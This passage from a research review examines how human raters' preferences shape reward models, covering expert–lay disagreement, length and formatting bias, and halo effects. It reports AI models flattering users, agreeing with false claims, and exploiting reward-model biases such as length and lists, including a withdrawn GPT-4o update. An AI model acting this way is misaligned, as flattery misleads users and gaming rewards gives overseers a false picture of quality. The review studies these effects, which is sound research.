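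| Subject of the criteria | Experts, before | Experts, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout (nutrition) | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Layout (mathematics) | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Ease of understanding (nutrition) | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Safety of a diet | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

Before they saw any responses, the experts seemed not to care about layout. Afterwards, they wrote about as many criteria on layout as the lay users did. So if someone doesn't mention a feature in their reasons, that is poor evidence that it has no weight in their judgments, because it may just not have come to mind.

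The difference over safety was more lasting, since no lay user at either stage wrote a criterion about whether a diet was safe. The dietitians also wanted responses to ask the user follow-up questions, which lay users hardly mentioned. With only five people in each group, small differences in the table mean little, but the lack of any safety criteria from lay users at both stages is stronger evidence that the groups differ.

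The counts for dietary information were nearly equal at first, which suggests that lay users care about facts too, but the two groups asked for different things. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, whereas one lay user wanted every ingredient and nutrition fact listed. A rater could use the dietitian's criterion to identify a bad recommendation, but a response that met the lay user's criterion would provide information that someone else would still have to interpret.

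### Skill or values?

A copy editor may differ from the nurse in skill, because they can't tell that a dose is wrong, or in values, because they can tell but don't mind. We can't tell which from vote counts, such as those in Jha's comparison of experts and crowds.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts and a larger group of crowd workers rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They answered 21 questions from four rating schemes, including how far the supporter had validated the other person's emotions. Median agreement was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between experts and the crowd. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions.

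Some of this looks like a lack of skill among the crowd workers. When the experts judged a response dismissive, at least one crowd worker read it as validating or understanding in 48% of cases. No two experts split that way. In one conversation, the supporter replied that everyone wishes things were different, and the experts thought this dismissed the person's own experience. Of four crowd workers, one thought it dismissed the person's emotions, another thought it validated them, and the other two thought it encouraged the person to go on or showed understanding.

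Training didn't reliably close the gap. The crowd workers who rated one set of conversations had received an hour of instruction, but on whether the supporter had explored the person's feelings they agreed with the experts at only 0.51. The experts agreed with one another at 0.74 or better. On whether the supporter expressed warmth or concern, however, the same crowd workers agreed with the experts at 0.70, which was higher than the agreement between any two experts. (The crowd had a slight advantage here, because the researchers compared it with the median of three experts, which is steadier than one expert's rating.)

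For one set of conversations, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. The crowd's ratings matched those people's ratings better than the experts' did on six of the nine questions for that set, with median agreement of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. The crowd's ratings may be more useful if the aim is for a chatbot to make people feel understood, while the experts' are more useful if the aim is to follow the principles of good communication, which might help people more in the long run.

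The researchers suspect that the crowd and the people seeking support agreed because both were being polite. Their measure of agreement penalises differences in the average rating, so two generous groups will match better than a generous group and a strict one, even if the two generous groups favour different responses. Comparing how each group ranked the responses would show whether the crowd recognised what helped.

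### Differences within one field

Another question is how close an expert's knowledge has to be to the topic. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) recruited five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, to rank AI-written reports on research questions. Two experts gave the same verdict on only 55% of pairs. This figure slightly understates their agreement, because it counts a tie declared by only one expert as a disagreement.

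In one round, the experts judged answers to existing questions in or near their own areas. In another, they wrote the questions themselves, on topics they knew very well. The researchers measured how often the experts' judgments matched those of an AI judge.

| Judgment | Questions near the expert's area | Expert's own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
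| Coverage of expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Share of claims supported by citations | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that deeper expertise changes people's assessments, and that AI judges resemble a general researcher more than a specialist. The evidence is weak. The two columns are based on 60 and 75 comparisons, and samples of that size would show a gap of at least eight points by chance about a third of the time. The two rounds also used different questions and one different AI system, and the second round had an extra expert.

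A follow-up gives somewhat better support. When the experts reviewed cases where the AI judge had disagreed with them about relevance, they firmly kept their own answer about 15–17% of the time in both rounds. They switched to the AI's answer more often on the existing questions, and decided that either answer was defensible more often on their own questions.

The clearest differences were between individuals. When the researchers compared each expert's overall rankings with that expert's scores for separate features, one expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed relevance and whether citations supported the claims. These profiles are rough because each expert contributed at most about 30 comparisons, but they fit the essay study well. People with the same training can weight the same features differently, so hiring by profession won't produce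 a panel with one set of values.

### What divides raters on the same pair

Another approach is to start with the response pairs that raters disagreed on and work out why. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets that kept each rater's verdict, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as divided if raters favoured different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

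Three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 divided pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes. The table shows the most common causes.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

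Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement between raters comes from personal preferences rather than mistakes. Their examples make this plausible. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and reasonable people could prefer either response.

These causes are the researchers' guesses, not the raters' own reasons. Responses also differ in length when raters agree, so a large length difference doesn't prove that length caused a disagreement. The researchers didn't label a matching sample of pairs on which raters agreed, so the table can't show whether length differences are more common where raters split. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, at 0.58 to 0.59.

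The number of divided pairs doesn't prove that tastes differ either. If four raters had identical tastes and each picked the better response 80% of the time, they would disagree on 59% of pairs. Three such raters would disagree on 48%. Both figures are higher than those in the study, although it also allowed ties and left out mild disagreements. The stronger evidence is that on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some raters thought one response was significantly better while others thought the other was. Raters who were merely inconsistent should produce fewer such strong disagreements.

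Whatever causes raters to disagree, reward models' scores barely reflect it. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict raters' pooled scores, from 1 to 5, in HelpSteer2. The average gap between the model's scores for two responses was 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were strongly divided, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. The model therefore scored strongly disputed pairs much more like pairs with a clear winner than like ties.

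Training on every vote instead of the pooled label didn't solve this. A reward model still has to predict from the text alone that a new pair will divide raters, and the training doesn't reward it for distinguishing such a pair from two responses of similar quality.

The researchers tested whether a small gap could identify divided pairs. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair ranks as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed, so guessing scores 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on pooled labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. The researchers then trained a model to predict a mean and a spread for each response, using all the raters' verdicts and the strength of their preferences. It scored 0.62 and 0.58 and predicted votes no less accurately. An earlier version by Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 0.55 and 0.57 but predicted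 votes much less accurately, perhaps because it discarded ties and the strength of preferences.

AI judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73% of the pairs on which raters agreed and 76% of those on which they were strongly divided. When raters were split over whether to refuse a request, the judge chose the response that complied in 68% of pairs and the refusal in 18%. A developer who replaced the divided raters with this judge would get consistent labels that mostly matched one side of the disagreement.

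### How far can stated reasons be trusted?

Raters may also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

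Nisbett and Wilson argued that people tend to explain their choices by naming causes that seem plausible, and are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. For AI responses, this suggests that raters will report an error they noticed quite reliably but under-report the effects of length, a confident tone or a response's place on the screen. A rater may say "It was more accurate" when bullet points had more influence on the choice. Expert raters may feel more pressure than crowd workers to cite accuracy, since they know that they were hired to check facts.

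Raters' reasons usually describe the responses. Xu and colleagues hid the words "Answer A" and "Answer B" in raters' explanations and asked a language model to restore them. The largest model they tried got 76% right for the experts' explanations, compared with 47% when the researchers attached each explanation to an unrelated question and pair of answers. For the crowd workers' shorter explanations, the figures were 65% and 54%. The experts' reasons therefore contained more detail that matched the text, which makes them useful descriptions. But like a shopper choosing stockings, a rater could describe an answer accurately and still be wrong about why they chose it.

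The answer format also matters. A short menu of reasons, like the one in the PreferRead study, makes answers easy to count but limits raters to the listed options. Free text avoids this limit, but someone has to sort the answers into categories.

Reasons collected after scoring may also differ from the standards raters used while scoring. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored AI-written business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. The experts described their criteria in a questionnaire only after they had finished scoring, so they may have been rationalising. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, while 25% were one point lower and 37.5% were one point higher. A description written after such a shift could fit the new standard better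 than the old one. The sample of repeated scores may have been tiny, though, since these percentages are all multiples of one eighth.

A sounder test would randomly vary one feature of a response and then ask raters for their reasons. If adding headings made a response win more often, but raters who saw the headings never mentioned layout, researchers would know the reasons were incomplete. They could also measure which features raters leave out most often and correct for those omissions.

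### Training on reasons

If reasons contain information that votes lack, adding them to training should help. Lin and colleagues tried this by adapting an eight-billion-parameter language model to imitate each of their nine experts. They used model editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's parameters. They compared three versions, all of which used examples of the expert's scores. The first added only the expert's background, the second also included the criteria the expert claimed to use, and the third added the expert's explanations for some of the example scores. The table shows the published results averaged across the nine experts.

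| Information about the expert | Scores predicted exactly | Experts for whom accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 29.4% | – |
| Background and criteria | 26.3% | 7 of 9 |
| Background, criteria and explanations | 24.3% | 7 of 9 |

With the criteria added, accuracy rose for one expert and stayed the same for another. If the criteria made no real difference, at least seven of the eight changes would be decreases only about one time in 28. So adding the criteria probably reduced accuracy in this experiment. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, and that this made their written rules misleading.

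The poor result may be due as much to the editing method as to the reasons. Developers designed this kind of editing to correct facts, such as the capital of a country, and a long account of how someone judges market size is very different from a fact like that. The researchers tested one editing method on one fairly small model. A stronger model that simply read the criteria before scoring might do better.

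That is closer to the approach of *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents not to reveal private information inappropriately when they communicate. According to *PiSAs* (2026), a later benchmark that tests the resulting model, the training data contain raters' labels for leaks, omissions and preferred responses. The raters also explained their judgments in their own words.

*PrivacyAlign* turns these ratings into a reward in two ways. In the first, a language model judge compares new responses using the full ratings, including the written reasons. In the second, a separate reward model learns to predict the raters' verdicts without access to their reasons. For each pair of responses, this model writes a short line of reasoning, says whether each response leaks information, and gives a preference score from −2 to +2. Both methods compare every pair in a group of new responses, so a group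 of eight would need 28 comparisons.

The first method can keep information that pooling loses. In the patient's case, two of three raters chose the response with the wrong dose, so a judge given only the votes would favour similar responses. If the nurse had supplied the hidden context behind their vote by writing that the dose was dangerously high, the judge could mark down any new response that repeated that dose, however warm and tidy it was.

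The drawback is that the judge needs ratings for each task the agent trains on. The second method can score responses to tasks that nobody has rated, but it can learn only patterns that occur often enough. Raters marked leaks in 57.6% of the training labels and omissions in only 16.7%, too few for the reward model to learn from, so it predicts only leaks. Its score could also miss a rare but serious problem, while a single written reason would be enough for the first judge to detect it.

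The judge also has to decide whose written reason matters most. It would see both the copy editor's note about clear headings and the nurse's note about the dose, and would choose between them using weights that nobody had stated. If the panel had included no nurse, the judge would have no note about the dose.

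## Where has one feature dominated, and what caused it?

Feature dominance occurs when one feature, often a superficial one, largely determines the pooled ratings. Researchers have documented it for length, formatting, refusals and agreement with the user, and it can start at any of four stages. Raters may favour the feature themselves. In the response pairs they see, the feature may coincide with something else they care about. The reward model may turn a slight preference in the votes into a strong one, and later training may make the feature far more pronounced than in anything the raters saw.

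One feature can dominate even when all the raters judge the same thing. If five copy editors all like bullet points, a reward model trained on their ratings would favour bullet points.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked length through the whole training process, using the small models of the time. They used three sets of comparisons. Human raters labelled the WebGPT set. In the Stack set, the winner was the answer with more upvotes on a technical forum. The RLCD set involved no raters, because its creators generated the winning and losing replies with different prompts, such as one asking for an unhelpful reply.

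| | WebGPT (raters) | Stack (upvotes) | RLCD (no raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Labels matched by always picking the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the gain in score that length doesn't explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |

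For the last row, the researchers grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and measured how much scores rose within each band. On WebGPT, scores hardly rose within bands, so nearly all of the improvement came from longer responses. The Stack figure is higher partly because those answers were already close to the length limit.

WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance (55.7% of the time), yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. A reward model that learned only this slight preference would typically score the longer answer just 0.23 higher (the natural logarithm of 0.557/0.443). But its scores would follow length perfectly, so training could raise them only by making answers longer. A weak preference can therefore dominate when the reward model fails to learn the stronger ones. Singhal and colleagues found signs of this failure. Their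 reward models had low confidence in most comparisons, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer response.

To test whether the data were at fault, the researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On Stack, the correlation with length disappeared, and a chat model trained on the balanced data wrote shorter answers than it had before training, yet beat the normally trained version 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models are the main source of the problem. The RLCD result supports this conclusion because that dataset had no raters, so raters' tastes or divided attention can't explain the correlation.

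They also trained chat models with a formula that scored nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

On WebGPT, the model trained for length beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a model trained with the ordinary reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. AI judges made these comparisons, and they may favour length too. But picking the longest of eight WebGPT responses from the starting model won only 48% of the time, even though it produced longer text than training with the formula did. Training for length must therefore have changed something else as well, perhaps making the answers more descriptive.

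### Formatting on a public leaderboard

A model can climb Arena's leaderboard by writing in a style that visitors like. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the site's Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference

The style difference for length is the gap between the two responses' lengths divided by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens have a difference of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a difference of 0.33. The model also counts headings, lists and bold text. Each feature has its own weight, γ.

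When style was held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models at the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had the largest effect of the style features, much larger than formatting. But the adjustment may remove more than style. If working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more accurate, the adjustment attributes some of the effect of accuracy to length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and hope to run randomised trials that measure the effects of length and formatting.

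LMArena noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added emojis and positive or negative sentiment to the adjustment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a site that ranks models by visitors' votes. This version wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis and took second place. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. Meta's tuning produced the high rank by appealing to visitors' tastes. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the gap in rank doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

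Formatting can also dominate because of the reward model. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis in human raters, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models. Adding biased comparisons amounting to less than 1% of a reward model's training data was enough to create a significant bias, which chat models then easily exploited.

### Finding features without a list

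Each of these studies began with a feature that somebody already suspected. Movva and colleagues designed their method, *What's In My Human Feedback?*, to find features that nobody had thought of.

The method turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for any one pair. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what they have in common, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers discard the feature if these labels don't match it.

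Up to this point the method hasn't used any votes. It has found the ways the paired responses differ, which Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences. A regression then relates each feature to the votes, holding length constant, to find the expressed preferences. Raters can't express a preference about something that never differs between the responses. If both responses to every medical question give the right dose, a panel of nurses will appear to put no weight on accuracy.

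PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the dominant feature depends on which responses raters compare. Both projects asked people to start conversations about their values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models. The responses differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, so PRISM can show whether people want a chatbot to discuss abortion at all. Community Alignment had one model write four responses that reflected diverse values. Because these differed in content, they can show whether people want travel advice that mentions the environment.

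Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The table lists some of the larger effects, including several from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings.

| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
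| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −34 |

People generally liked direct answers and structured formatting, but most other preferences depended on the dataset. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, which was what PRISM's raters disliked most. A developer who merges these datasets trains the reward model on opposing preferences, without labels showing which group each vote came from. However, the groups also saw different prompts and followed different instructions, so these reversals don't show that two people looking at the same pair of responses would judge different features.

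The features found this way achieved 93% of a reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes another method, in which a language model reads comparisons and proposes rules that might explain them, such as "select the more polite output". The method keeps the rules that best help an AI judge reproduce the votes. In a test by Movva and colleagues, 43 of their own top 50 features helped to predict votes, compared with 28 of 50 rules from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Those rules missed Arena's preferences for formatting and unsafe responses, but they tended to be broader, so the two methods may complement each other.

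### Refusals on Arena

Refusing a request had the largest effect on Arena votes. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one model had declined to write something toxic or sexual and the other had written it, and voters overwhelmingly picked the model that complied. A refusal is hard to overlook, and the voters had typed the requests themselves, so their votes seem to express a real preference that more attention or expertise wouldn't change.

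A reward model trained on these votes picked the right response on only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other kinds of question. The two Arena releases they used contain about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small number of labels had a large effect.

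Reversing the same labels also changed the leaderboard. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, and Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places. The reversal is a correction only if the voters' wishes shouldn't count here. That is reasonable for toxic content, but the reversal replaces the voters' judgment with the developer's rather than measuring theirs more accurately.

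### A misleading weight

The responses in Community Alignment suggest that sustainability drew a 34-point penalty because it was raised when users hadn't asked about it. When a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, one response recommended a classic tuxedo, while another began by arguing that sustainability should be at the forefront of fashion choices and suggested renting or thrift shopping. A beginner who wanted help building a website got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

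Raters probably rejected these responses for straying from the question. The pairs caused this, because a model instructed to express diverse values had brought up sustainability where nobody had asked about it. If sustainability appears only in answers that stray, it is impossible to determine from those votes whether raters disliked the topic or the straying. A reward model trained on them could then penalise sustainability even when a user asks how to cut a factory's emissions.

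Developers would need to collect new comparisons, either on questions where sustainability is relevant or between responses where one strays onto some other topic. Relabelling the existing comparisons wouldn't help, because the raters made sensible choices.

### How heavily do errors count?

Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, so their results provide little evidence about accuracy. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used the older approach of choosing features in advance, which made it possible to include errors among them. GPT-4-Turbo scored about 5,200 pairs of Arena responses on 29 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature influenced the votes. The table shows the chance that a response wins if it is better on one feature and equal on all the others, averaged over different kinds of request.

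| Feature | Human voters | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Fewer minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |

Human voters also favoured responses that supported their opinions and disliked responses that admitted a model's limits, which fits the later finding about refusals. In casual conversation and discussions of values, they favoured length more than any other feature.

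On the Bradley-Terry scale, severe errors have a weight of 0.53 for people and 1.16 for GPT-4-Turbo. But GPT-4-Turbo also supplied the error labels. When the researchers checked these labels, they agreed with 85.1% of them. An error the model missed as a judge was probably missing from the labels too, so a person who caught it would seem to have rejected a sound response. The true gap between people and the model is therefore probably smaller than the one in the table.

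The study also treats all voters as one person, so it doesn't show how the 62.9% came about. Every voter might care moderately about severe errors, or about a quarter of them might catch and reject every severe error while the rest choose at random. Both would give roughly the same figure, but voters differ in what they attend to only in the second case.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji avoided unreliable error labels by planting flaws in machine-written answers. When crowd workers, experts and AI judges compared the answers, those with factual errors did better than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This is good evidence that obvious flaws can outweigh factual errors.

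Li and colleagues also tested whether their weights could be used to win votes. They told chat models to display the three features that a judge liked most. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 82%. With two of the researchers as judges, the same approach raised the win rates of the four models tested by 0 to 3.75 points, or at most three questions out of 80. Displaying the least popular features lowered their win rates by 2.5 to 20 points. A feature that predicts people's votes may not win many more of them when a model adds it on purpose.

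### Agreement with the user

Chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which users added a remark such as "I believe the answer is X". When X was wrong, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

When one feature dominates, the usual explanation is that the raters caused it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) related 23 features to the raters' votes in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also rewarded truthfulness.

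The weight a developer gives to users' ratings also seems to matter. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Users may well have clicked on what pleased them, and OpenAI had chosen how much those clicks would count.

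More recent evidence weakens the case against raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They had an AI grader place responses on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly agreeing, and judge whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched human judgments of inappropriate agreement about 92% of the time.

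| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two responses differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Some of this preference was justified. In HH-RLHF, raters favored the more agreeable response by 14.5 points when users made valid factual claims, but by only 3.4 when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. Arena was more worrying, because the margin rose from 14.2 points for the valid claims to 23.4 for the invalid ones. In Community Alignment, raters preferred the less agreeable response to those invalid claims by 2.3 points.

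These results are compatible with the 2023 finding. A feature can be among the strongest of 23 and still have a modest effect, and matching a user's beliefs includes agreeing with correct ones. The differences between datasets suggest that the rater's role matters. Arena's voters judge replies to their own claims, while HH-RLHF's raters only imagined themselves in the user's place.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found two causes that don't involve raters. They trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than a model whose judge was told to play those values down. The experiment shows that such instructions can increase inappropriate agreement, but not that they usually do, because the researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values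 pushed agreement in both directions.

The larger effect came from placing a profile of the user just before the question, which required no training and raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. A chatbot that remembers its users may therefore flatter them more even if its raters never rewarded flattery.

### Changing one feature at a time

Most of this evidence is correlational, so it can't separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) changed features one at a time. A language model rewrote a response to add a feature such as jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should have affected both.

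They did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each. Three people, four reward models and three AI judges rated every pair. Across all five features, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs.

Lists were the exception. The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. The reward models therefore learned their preference for lists from raters.

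Vagueness and jargon gave the opposite result. Reward models favoured both far more than people did and contradicted the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Here the problem comes from the reward models or their training data. In that data, when only one response in a pair used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, a small advantage similar to that of longer answers in WebGPT.

Reward models and people each chose the flattering version about half the time, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. Choosing at random would have produced 50% disagreement, so the reward models had learned little about when people accept flattery. The AI judges were more clearly biased, choosing the flattering version 75–85% of the time.

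Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing response had an exaggerated feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, both of which the models had overvalued, but rose slightly for lists and flattery, which they had not. The human judgments are a fairly rough measure, because a majority of three raters can hide a split, and people may notice a feature more easily when it is the main difference between two responses.

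### What later training adds

One feature's dominance can also grow after the original ratings have been collected. Many developers train in rounds: a chat model writes new responses, an automatic judge compares them, and the model learns from the results. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, ran four such rounds without new human ratings.

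| Training | Average length of a response (characters) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 901 |
| Original comparisons only | 1,409 |
| Four more rounds, judged by a reward model | 1,709 |
| Four more rounds, judged by the chat model itself | 2,412 |
| Four more rounds with a fixed mix of features | 1,187 |

On a separate test, the models in the third and fourth rows became worse at recognising honest and harmless responses as the rounds went on. The last row shows the researchers' remedy. They used GPT-4o to guess which features, such as clarity or a particular tone, had decided each original comparison, then used instructions to the chat model to keep the mix of features the same in later rounds. With this, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.81 on honesty and from 0.47 to 0.73 on harmlessness. The guesses may not match why anyone preferred a response, but they were evidently good enough to slow the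 drift.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, looked for the same tendency inside a model. They trained a small add-on that could strengthen or weaken the internal features of two versions of Google's Gemma 2, leaving the models themselves unchanged. They then switched off the add-on's changes to one group of features at a time and measured how much worse it did on the training objective. In the larger model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the changes to style features, such as list formatting and punctuation, but to only 2.67 without the changes to features related to honesty, safety and ethics.

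The preference labels came from ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 scores, so human raters weren't directly responsible. The add-on is also an imperfect substitute for ordinary training. It reduced the larger model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 76% to zero, while ordinary training on preferences left that score intact.

### Shared bias or divided attention?

The cases have different causes, and in several of them raters played little part.

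| Case | Most likely cause | What it shows about raters |
|---|---|---|
| Length in WebGPT | Reward model exaggerating a slight preference | A weak average preference |
| Length in RLCD | Reward model and artificial pairs | Nothing, as there were no raters |
| Lists and bold text | Raters' taste, which developers then exploit | A shared bias, with a minority who disagree |
| Refusals on Arena | Voters' wishes | A bias shared by voters on one site |
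| Sustainability | Response pairs | Probably a shared dislike of irrelevance |
| Vagueness and jargon | Reward model or its training data | No matching bias in the human majority |
| Agreement with the user | Raters in part, along with AI judges, the mix of rewards and user profiles | A weak bias that varies between datasets |
| Growing length over repeated rounds | Later training | Nothing, as nobody collected new ratings |

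None of these cases has been shown to result from raters attending to different features. The opposite preferences for jokes and informality come closest, but they appear between whole datasets rather than between raters judging the same pair of responses. The minority who prefer paragraphs to lists judged the same kinds of response as the majority, but they have different tastes and may have noticed the layout just as clearly.

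This doesn't rule out the mechanism in the five-rater example, where length came first in the pooled score without being anyone's main concern. Most of these studies combined the raters before estimating any weights, so they couldn't have detected it. Researchers could look for it by estimating each rater's weights separately in a dataset with many votes per person. If length has the largest weight for most raters, they share a bias. If most raters give more weight to some other feature, and that feature varies from rater to rater, then length dominates the pooled score only because their main concerns differ.

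## Do separate scores measure separate features?

A multi-objective reward model can learn to separate accuracy from tone only if its training ratings separate them. If raters who like a response give it high marks for everything, training on five scores is much like training on one.

### What a halo looks like in the data

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences a judge's ratings of specific qualities. *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.58 with ratings of leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. More intelligent cadets may well make better leaders, but it's harder to believe that intelligence is so strongly related to physique.

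Ratings of AI responses could show the same pattern. Suppose accuracy and tone are unrelated and vary by the same amount. If a rater adds half a point to the accuracy score for every extra point of tone, the two scores will correlate at 0.45. But a rater with no halo effect would produce the same correlation if friendlier responses really were more accurate to that degree.

Researchers who study essay marking try to detect a halo by estimating the score an essay should get on each criterion, given its quality and the marker's strictness, and subtracting this from the actual score. If a marker who scores an essay higher than expected on grammar also tends to score it higher than expected on argument, that suggests a halo.

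Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied this test to AI models and trained human markers. The humans' raw scores on different criteria correlated at 0.54 to 0.74, which Sunkavalli attributes mostly to real differences between writers. The leftover correlations were 0.00 to 0.26 when estimated from the humans' scores alone, but 0.36 to 0.59 when the AI models' scores were included. The humans' scores were the same in both cases, so even this test gives no firm figure for the size of a halo.

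### Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report how closely the other four ratings followed helpfulness, with the figures for the first HelpSteer dataset alongside.

| Rating | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
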